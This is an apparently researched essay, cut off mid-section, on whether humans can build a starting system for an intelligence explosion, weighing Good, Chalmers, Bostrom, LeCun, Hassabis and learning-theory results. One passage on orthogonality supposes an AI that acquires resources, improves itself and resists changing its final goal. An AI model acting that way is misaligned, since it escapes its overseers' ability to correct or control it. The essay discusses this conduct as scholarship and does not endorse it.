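# Are humans generally intelligent enough to build superintelligence?

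## The question, the key terms and the dilemma

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, those machines design better ones again, and progress speeds up. The process would lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have debated the idea since the 1960s, and much of the debate concerns how fast the process would run once it had begun. But somebody must build the first machine, and humans are the obvious candidates. It is an open question whether they are intelligent enough to do it, and whether that depends on human intelligence being general, meaning able to learn to solve a very broad range of problems.

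### The missing premise in the 1965 argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

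A machine that beats every human at design can design something better than any human could, but it does not follow that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap in the inference by requiring that humans designed the machine. The machine is then within the range of what humans can design, and because it is a better designer than any human, it can go beyond that range.

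So the argument relies on human ability both to build the first machine and as the standard that machine then surpasses. If the machine had come from a lucky accident that no human could have planned, Good's inference would fail, and we would have to ask separately whether the machine could design a better one.

Good thought that people would need to "understand more about the human brain or human thought or both" to design the first ultraintelligent machine. But Good also thought that they could do without much of this understanding if they built a large artificial neural network. With well-chosen parameters, which people would find by successive approximation, the network would learn what words mean through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, on principles that Good declined to guess.

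Good thought human-level machine intelligence was close to ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since there was an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence out of it "at double the cost", though the factor of two was a guess. He also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

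### Where human ability enters

Chalmers replaces Good's single leap with smaller steps and three grades of machine. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist within centuries.
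2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again with that proviso.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within centuries, give or take an extra one, unless a defeater gets in the way.

A defeater is anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. A lack of capacity is not a defeater, so the proviso does not cover the possibility that people lack the capacity, and Chalmers has to argue against that possibility directly.

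People do the work in step 1, and probably most of it in step 2. For step 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so creatures with foresight should manage it faster. For step 2, he claims that people will make AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

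Machines do most of the work in step 3, and a little algebra shows what humans must contribute. Let *G* be a measurable ability, such as programming skill, and let *G′(x)* be the highest level of *G* that *x* can build into another system. Chalmers calls *G* self-amplifying relative to *x* if two conditions hold. First, *x* can build a system with a higher level of *G* than its own, so *G′(x)* > *G(x)*. Second, in every later system in the sequence, a rise in *G* brings at least a proportionate rise in *G′*.

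Now let AI₀ be us, and suppose we build AI₁ with δ times our own *G*, where δ is greater than 1. By proportionality, the best that AI₁ can build has at least δ times the *G* of the best that we can build. Since the best we can build is at least as good as AI₁, AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own *G*. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and after *n* generations *G* is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations if each has 10 per cent more *G* than the last, and seven if each has twice as much.

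The question about human ability is whether *G′*(us) > *G*(us). If this inequality is false, the result is what Chalmers calls "failure of takeoff", in which higher intelligence is possible but humans are not at a point from which they can create it. Chalmers claims only that the arguments for steps 1 and 2 give some reason to believe that people are at a takeoff point for abilities such as programming. The proportionality condition is separate, and is similar to the requirement in growth models that *r*, the returns to research, exceed 1.

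Chalmers notes that the chain could start with a system well below human level, if that system could improve itself or design better systems. The relevant machine is therefore the "starting system", the first one able to design a better successor without relying on human researchers, whatever its general level. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term, covering any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Recursive self-improvement can occur without leading to an intelligence explosion, which requires sustained acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on the subject, points out that gains over a few generations do not imply such acceleration.

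### What would count as superintelligence

The difficulty also depends on which kind of superintelligence people are trying to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

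Someone who can build a machine as intelligent as a person and run it on much faster hardware has a speed superintelligence. Copying that machine a million times and getting the copies to cooperate may produce a collective superintelligence. Only quality superintelligence requires a mind of a higher kind than the builders' own. Bostrom argues that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. If he is right, building the easiest form is enough to reach the others eventually. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence, so a very fast human-level machine, which is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, does not even reach AI+ by Chalmers's.

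Researchers disagree about how much faster thinking helps by itself. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts an old example to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has tried. He argues that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, and that Walsh's point is speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurately simulated dog. Yampolskiy's reply is also speculation. Either way, the dog is a poor guide to people, because a sped-up human researcher starts with the skills the dog lacks.

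### The dilemma

In this report, people are *sufficient* if they have enough ability to build a starting system, whatever else is true of their intelligence. Whether or not people are sufficient, there is a problem with the usual account, in which people build a machine as intelligent as themselves and the machine then continues the work towards superintelligence.

If people are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, then a machine that equals them at AI research is too, and it can continue without them. But people have had their intelligence for a long time, so we have to explain why they didn't start this process long ago. And if human minds already have everything the job requires, perhaps a machine can differ from them only in degree, with more speed, more memory and more copies.

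If people are not sufficient, they cannot start the process by design. Building a machine that merely equals them would not help, because it would get stuck where they do. Chalmers mentions a version of this possibility in which the limit on human building ability falls exactly at human-level intelligence. He finds it not very plausible in advance, and it would indeed be an odd coincidence. A limit somewhere below the human level would be less odd, and it would undermine the usual account just as much.

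Yampolskiy points out that human programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. Human-level ability may therefore not be enough for a machine to understand itself, and nobody knows how far above that level it would have to be.

One of several replies is that people can read their source code but can hardly edit it. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, an online answer to that question, says that nearly all humans have general intelligence, but that they aren't superintelligent because their brains have limited computing power and they lack full access to their own instincts. Software has neither restriction, since its owners can add hardware and change the code.

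Bostrom has another reply, though his remark was about technology in general. In a line quoted on organism.earth, he says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they hold that position because they got there first. We should expect a species that is only just able to do something to take a long time to do it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) holds that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. The loop would become an explosion if it could sustain itself without more computing power or human researchers. The paper also notes that there is no agreed measure of how automated AI research is, so it is hard to tell how close the loop is to that point.

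The replies about editing and late arrival show how sufficiency could be true despite the long delay, but they are not evidence that it is true. Only the claim about today's loop can be checked directly.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Walsh has a more basic objection to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Defenders of this idea say that people are the only creatures intelligent enough to design new intelligence, and that what they design will not have to wait for slow reproduction and evolution. Walsh objects that this sort of argument "supposes its conclusion". Anyone who assumes that people can design a machine intelligent enough to start the process has already assumed that people are intelligent enough to start it, which is what the argument was meant to show.

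The charge is correct against that particular defence, because a premise that restates the conclusion gives no reason to believe it. But a bad argument that human intelligence is sufficient is not evidence that it is insufficient. Walsh writes only that we "may or may not" have enough intelligence. The same article predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and adds that people may have to program much of it "painfully" themselves, which implies a fairly high opinion of human builders. Walsh doubts that the superhuman machine would then improve itself at a runaway pace.

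Chalmers mostly escapes the charge. His premises about emulation, evolution and extendible methods do not mention a takeoff point, and a person could accept or reject each of them without having decided whether people are at one. The premises may still be weak. Walsh quotes Chalmers's claim that people will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon after producing AI by machine learning, and asks why this is likely when such algorithms have not improved quickly or easily. This is a question of evidence, and the evidence has changed since 2016, when Walsh could write that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in it had taken human intelligence. The research speedups that AI companies now report are at least a partial exception.

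Walsh also argues from the history of science that, because Copernicus and Darwin showed humans to be less special than they had supposed, there is no reason to expect a tipping point at the human level. Walsh adds that it is unclear whether "human level" means the level of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. But if nothing special happens at the human level, there need not be a barrier to building better minds there either. (Yampolskiy replies that some people think the level is special because of computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory.) A sceptic needs to say little about any of this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating.

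### Generality, sufficiency and headroom

The dilemma is persuasive largely because it treats three questions as one: whether humans are generally intelligent, whether they are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, and whether intelligence greater than theirs is possible.

Generality is the breadth of problems that a mind can learn to solve, and the term means little unless we specify the set of problems. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that no mature formal theory of generality exists, but roughly describes a more general mind as one that can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. Breadth is also distinct from level of ability. *general intelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry, warns that people confuse the two because humans are the only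 known minds with such breadth, and that the two might not go together in minds of a very different design.

Being intelligent enough to build superintelligence means being able to do that one job. Chalmers's algebra still works if programming skill replaces intelligence, and a builder with that skill and few others would meet its conditions.

Headroom is how far intelligence can exceed the human level. Hardly anyone disputes headroom in speed. Bostrom puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons. Headroom in kind, which a quality superintelligence would need, is more doubtful. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) finds it "not at all clear" that there is room above human-level intelligence for exponential improvement, or for more than a few degrees of improvement. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive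 near an upper bound. Both views are judgements of plausibility and aren't based on measurement.

The table shows which combinations are consistent. In it, "headroom" means headroom in kind, and "every solvable problem" means every problem that some possible mind could solve in practice.

| What people can in practice learn to solve | Are people sufficient? | Is there headroom? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
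| Every solvable problem | Yes | Yes | No. A higher kind of mind would have nothing to add. |
| Every solvable problem | Yes | No | Yes. Machines could still be faster and more numerous. |
| Every solvable problem | No | Either | No, if a starting system is possible at all. Building one would be a solvable problem. |
| A limited range | Yes | Yes | Yes. The range only has to include building a starting system. |
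| A limited range | Yes | No | Yes. Machines would meet the same limits sooner. |
| A limited range | No | Either | Yes. People could not start the climb, however high it goes. |

The puzzle about what lies above a sufficient species depends on the strongest kind of generality. If people can in practice learn to solve everything, nothing of a higher kind is left. But sufficiency doesn't require that much generality, because people could be unable to learn many things and still be able to build a machine that builds a better one. Someone who believes in sufficiency therefore has to explain the delay, but doesn't have to defend the generality of the human mind.

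Likewise, showing that human intelligence is limited does not show that people are not intelligent enough to build superintelligence, unless the limit applies to that task.

### Groups and blind search

A claim about what "people" can do may be about individuals or groups. Perhaps no individual could build a starting system, but a laboratory could, or a whole research field with its libraries and factories. In that case, human ability would be sufficient only collectively.

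This changes what "a machine equal to us" has to mean. A machine that matched one good researcher would be as stuck as that researcher is alone. To carry on the process, AI systems would have to match the group. Copying makes this easier, because once software equals one researcher, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a thousand copies. But copying may not be enough. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a collective does well only on tasks that it can split into parallel parts, and that communication adds overhead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls it implausible that, in AI research, enough copies of a less capable system could substitute for a more capable one.

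There is weak formal support for the idea that a group could design a successor more intelligent than any of its members. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) discusses an argument that a designer must be more intelligent than its successor, on at least one mathematical measure of intelligence, if it knows the successor's code and knows that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. The argument does not apply to two designers who each know only part of the code. Their successor might therefore be more intelligent than both, but this does not show that any pair of designers could build such a successor.

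The other way around the dilemma is to search for a superintelligence instead of designing one. A search can find things that the people running it could not have planned and may not understand. Evolution is the standard example, since it produced human beings without having any intelligence. Chalmers doubts that writing the program directly is likely to succeed. He suggests that people might instead evolve AI by variation and selection, or set up a learning system and expose it to the right environment. Good's neural network is a similar case, since it was meant to learn the meanings of words without its builders having solved the problems of semantics. Yampolskiy's programmers cannot understand their own DNA, but this would not hinder them in running a search, because they would not need to understand what it produces.

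Chalmers lists ways in which the evolutionary precedent could be misleading. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. If it needed neither, people who couldn't design a starting system could still build one, because setting up and running a search counts as building. A machine that only equalled people could then make further progress by running the same search.

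But Good's argument still has a gap here. Humans didn't design a machine that came out of a search, so it may be better at design than any human and still be unable to design its own superior. It could go on searching, but if it only searches as well as people do, each generation will take as much computing and testing as the last, and better machines will arrive at a steady pace. For an explosion, each machine would also have to make it possible to find the next one faster or with less computing and testing. *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists computing bottlenecks and rising validation costs among the things that could hold back long-term growth.

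## Are human minds general? Arguments from computation and learning theory

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" and added, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

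LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people play badly because brains lack the speed and memory to explore its huge tree of possible moves. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he counts both human brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". On chess, he found it amazing that people invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

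Much of this disagreement is about which problems to count, so both could be right. Hassabis meant the problems a brain could learn to solve with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun meant those it can learn to solve with the time and memory it has.

### The case from universal computation

Hassabis was relying on an idea from Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of it. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same rules, so they can imitate any Turing machine given enough paper and patience. The Church-Turing thesis is the converse claim that some Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules.

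This equivalence is the universality that Yampolskiy invoked against Walsh, though he noted that the thesis may not be provable. That doubt hardly matters here, because it is about whether machines can do everything people can. Anyone can check that people can imitate the machines by working through a machine's steps with pencil and paper.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He considers the suggestion that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper, and that brains are "already universal" in the computations they can perform. He also holds that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything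 that can be explained. According to the post, he thinks an AI would be a universal explainer too, with no qualitative difference between it and a person.

If Deutsch is right, machines can exceed us only in speed and memory, there is no headroom in kind, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible. People would also be sufficient, at least in principle, since how to build a mind is presumably one of the things that can be explained. Deutsch has a separate argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School. The laws of physics allow a computer to emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like, and a brain is a physical object. (The same essay reports that the field had made no progress in six decades. That is long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

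Universal computation does not imply universal explanation. A commenter on the post about Deutsch points out that a kindergartener already knows enough arithmetic to carry out any operation a computer can, one step at a time. But the child would not know what the steps were for, and could not work them out again after forgetting them. The child is universal in Turing's sense but understands very little. Explaining things takes some further ability, and no theorem shows that people have it without limit.

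The inference that machines could exceed us only in speed and memory also ignores differences in the programs they run. Two identical computers are equally universal, but one may run a good chess program and the other a bad one, and the difference in their play has nothing to do with speed or memory. Deutsch could reply that a person can always learn the better program. That's sometimes true, but some programs take so many steps that a person could never finish a game with them.

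On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected to Deutsch that the memory and speed of human brains are not so easy to expand, and that people differ. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. The survey doesn't refute Deutsch, because it measured what people had learned, not what they could learn. But it does show how hard Deutsch's claim is to test, since one can always say that someone who never learned something would have learned it with more time or interest.

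I think the objection about memory and speed is stronger.

Pencil and paper increase how much a person can store, but not how much they can hold in mind at once or how long they live. Someone who read one line of an explanation every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would read about 2.5 billion lines. If an explanation is longer than that and nobody can shorten it, lack of time prevents any individual from following it, just as lacking a necessary mental ability would.

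### The case from specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out LeCun's side of the argument at greater length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They separate two claims about human generality. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many broad things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that humans can specialise in any task they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both claims circular, because people who make them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

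They dispute the second claim using the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. They explain this by arguing that evolution made people good at what survival required. This would also explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people.

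Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, with general intelligence, which Hassabis uses to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say that people have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines, which they call far from obvious, finite memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

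Hassabis's claim, though, was about what a brain could learn with enough time and memory. The fact that real brains don't have enough of either is a reason to think the claim doesn't matter much in practice, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is not general, but argues from a definition. An agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so one counterexample is enough to rule people out. By 2020, narrow AI systems could do several things that no unaided person can, such as estimating a face from a voice recording, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. To show that people could never learn a task, rather than that nobody has learned it yet, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast a brain can process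 the material and checking whether it could get through it in 120 years.

Under this definition, only a system that can learn everything learnable is general. No species qualifies, because some animals can do things that people can't, and vice versa. Yampolskiy accepts this and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, which he takes to settle the takeoff debate in favour of a fast takeoff "from definitions". But a definition can't settle how fast something will happen. If AGI means a system that can learn everything, then the first machine to match human researchers is not yet AGI, and we still don't know how long it would take to get from that machine to AGI.

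François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Yampolskiy quotes at length, treats generality as a matter of degree. At the lower levels, a system copes with new cases of a familiar task, or with surprises across a family of related tasks. The next level, "human-centric extreme generalization", covers the tasks that fit within human experience. Chollet considers this general, but only "in a limited sense". Universality, a higher level still, would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. Chollet doubts that people have it, because they cannot handle four dimensions, plan well beyond a few years or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

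Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. This is true only if "general" has to mean "over all problems", and the table shows how much depends on that definition.

| Set of problems | Who uses it | Do people cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything computable, with unlimited time and memory | Hassabis | Yes, if the brain approximates a Turing machine |
| Everything that can be explained | Deutsch | Deutsch conjectures that they do |
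| Everything that some agent can learn efficiently | Yampolskiy | No |
| Tasks within human experience | Chollet | Yes, by definition |
| All possible functions, with realistic memory | Goldfeder and colleagues | No, and neither does any physical computer |

### Counting the problems that are out of reach

The last row of the table follows from arithmetic. A Boolean function takes *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are 2^n possible combinations of inputs, and a function can return either value for each one, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. There are 16 functions of two inputs and about 4.3 billion of five.

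Now take a mind that can store 10^15 bits, a round figure of the size people often assume for the human brain. Its store has 2^(10^15) possible states, and each state can represent at most one function, so the mind can represent at most 2^(10^15) functions. The full table of answers for any function with 49 inputs has about 5.6 × 10^14 entries and fits in the store, but with 50 inputs the table has about 1.126 × 10^15 entries, too many to store in full. The mind can then represent at most one function in every 2^(1.26 × 10^14), a number with about 38 trillion digits.

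Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, but every physical computer with the same memory has the same limit. More memory barely helps. A memory a thousand times larger could hold any function of up to 59 inputs, and one of 10^80 bits, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe, could hold any function of up to 265. Even a superintelligence could represent almost none of the functions of 300 inputs, so the calculation can't show that people are narrow compared with the machines they might build.

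Hardly anyone would want most of the missing functions, because they are noise. A function with a simple pattern has a short description, such as "answer 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1", which works for 50 inputs or 50 million. Nearly all other functions have no description much shorter than the full table of answers.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation methods in 1997. To see the idea in learning, suppose a learner has to guess a Boolean function of two inputs after seeing its output for three of the four input combinations. Whatever those three outputs are, exactly two of the 16 possible functions fit them, and those two differ on the fourth. Either guess about the fourth output is right for one function and wrong for the other, so every learner is right about the unseen case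 half the time, averaged over all 16 functions.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be general over everything computable. They add that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This makes sense if the tasks have nothing in common, but a system that has learned arithmetic for one task can reuse it for others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete.

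Chollet points out that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. In the real universe, the laws of physics make some problems far more likely to come up than others. Yampolskiy mentions related work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks succeed partly because physics favours simple patterns with symmetry and local structure. A learner suited to such patterns can do well on a vast range of real problems and still do no better than chance when averaged over all conceivable ones. Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI could get around the theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but the theorem would still apply because a method of choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm.

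### Measuring intelligence over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that covers every computable environment without weighting them all equally. They called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about a billionth. The total score lies between 0 and 1.

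Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and an agent that expects simple patterns scores higher than one that expects noise. People could therefore score well despite failing at nearly all Boolean functions of 50 inputs. But nobody knows what they would score, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

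Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the measure to ask whether intelligence has an upper limit. On this scale it does, because a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but real agents could get closer and closer to it. Hutter writes that, at face value, an upper limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

Hutter compares tic-tac-toe with chess. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, an agent could easily learn to play perfectly, and more intelligence would be useless. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of every game is infeasible, so players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit. Whether this counts as an explosion depends partly on how intelligence is measured. If *I* is a score with a maximum of 1, we could instead use 1/(1 − *I*). A rise from 0.9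 to 0.99 then becomes a rise from 10 to 100, and the new score goes to infinity as the old one approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny advantage could still decide which agent survives or holds power, as a split second can decide a race.

Hutter considers the possibility that humans are already close to the top of the intelligence scale, so that machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. He doubts it because dogs are more intelligent than worms, people are more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good argument that the series ends with us. The mathematics makes the question of how much headroom remains more precise, but the answer is still a judgement of plausibility.

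### Building AI is a single problem

None of these results directly shows whether people are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, because people only need to solve one problem, building a starting system, rather than do well on average over all problems. A learner that does no better than chance on average can still excel at a particular task. Likewise, people could write the program for a starting system even if almost all functions of 50 inputs are too complex for them to represent. As with Good's neural network, they don't need to be able to picture the finished machine in full.

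Those who deny that human intelligence is general often cite chess. The best chess programs play better than Carlsen, but they were written by people who couldn't play that well themselves. Yampolskiy's examples are similar, since people built the systems that recover passwords from typing sounds. Being unable to do a task therefore doesn't imply being unable to build a machine that does it. This doesn't establish that humans are intelligent enough to build superintelligence, because winning at chess is much easier to specify than being a good AI researcher.

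Universality doesn't establish sufficiency either, except in a sense too weak to be useful. If some program would work as a starting system, a person who could recognise it could in principle find it by trying every program in order of length. But there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, and a computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. People need shortcuts that work for this problem, and the universality of computation doesn't guarantee that they will find any.

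Generality may still affect which method would work. Chollet notes that if there is a universal algorithm for intelligence and the human brain implements it, reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest route, and AI research would be a problem with a final solution. If the brain is instead a collection of abilities that suit human tasks and little else, AI research has no such end point. A copy of the brain would then lack the abilities we lack, though it might still be good enough at AI research to continue the work.

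LeCun denies that people are general but still expects them to build superintelligence. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* reports that he thinks human-level machine intelligence is possible, and *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online post, reports his prediction that machines will one day outdo people in every field where people show intelligence. Deutsch thinks that people are general, and also that AGI must be possible. These are only opinions, but they show that one can take either side on generality and still believe humans are intelligent enough to build superintelligence.

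Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. AI research is a task that humans do, so such a system could learn to do it better than they can. That is close to the machine in Good's argument, although Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of general intelligence.

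### What kind of intelligence an explosion needs

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an intelligence explosion needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a problem and reconsider what the problem is. They are discussing the argument that AI threatens human existence, which combines two premises. The first is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise needs general intelligence, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

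They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter and may decide to lose one to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier. It can be superhuman at chess, but it has no information about the rest of the world, so it is hard to see how it would improve itself or seize resources.

If they are right, a starting system would need this wider ability, because designing a better AI system includes deciding what counts as better. People have this ability, no matter how few Boolean functions they can represent. The ability is much less than universality, so the limits that LeCun and Yampolskiy describe don't show that people lack what the explosion argument needs.

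Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would have good reason to reconsider its plans, acquire resources and improve itself, because each would lead to more paperclips. It could also reflect on its final goal, but would judge any change by the goal it already had, and so would rarely make one.

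Müller and Cannon anticipate this sort of reply. They say that instrumental intelligence becomes general if it includes stepping back from the problem, and they ask why such a system would not also question its final goal. The disagreement matters much more for how dangerous the machine would be than for whether people can build one, because both sides expect a self-improving machine to be able to look beyond its immediate task.

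## Experiments on how broadly people can learn

People can learn an unfamiliar video game in minutes, while the learning programs of 2018 needed millions of moves. This may be because people have a better general method of learning, or because games are full of things they already understand, such as ladders and keys. Which explanation is right matters to the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun, because knowledge of the familiar world helps little with other kinds of problems.

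### A video game without the familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this by changing how a game looked without changing its underlying structure. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a monster. The researchers recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal.

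| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
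| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual information were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish the game only by memorising it.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to process visually, the researchers tested a learning program on simpler versions. The program had no built-in information about ladders or keys. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the climbable surfaces didn't significantly change its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built to treat things that look alike in the same way. For the other changes, at least, people slowed down because they could no longer use what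 they knew.

Knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, a princess was in plain view and the rewards were hidden. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that people feel more general than they are. But people still finished the version with no visual cues, in 20 minutes on average, while the learning programs of the time could not solve even the original at that size. The players still knew that things fall and what the arrow keys do. Either that knowledge helped them a great deal or people also had a better way of learning than the programs did, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

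### Long routes and the fourth dimension

In the travelling salesperson problem, the solver has to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, too many to check by hand, but people can find good ones by eye. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) had 28 people solve 28 of these problems and gave them feedback on the length of their routes. The participants' routes were close to the shortest possible.

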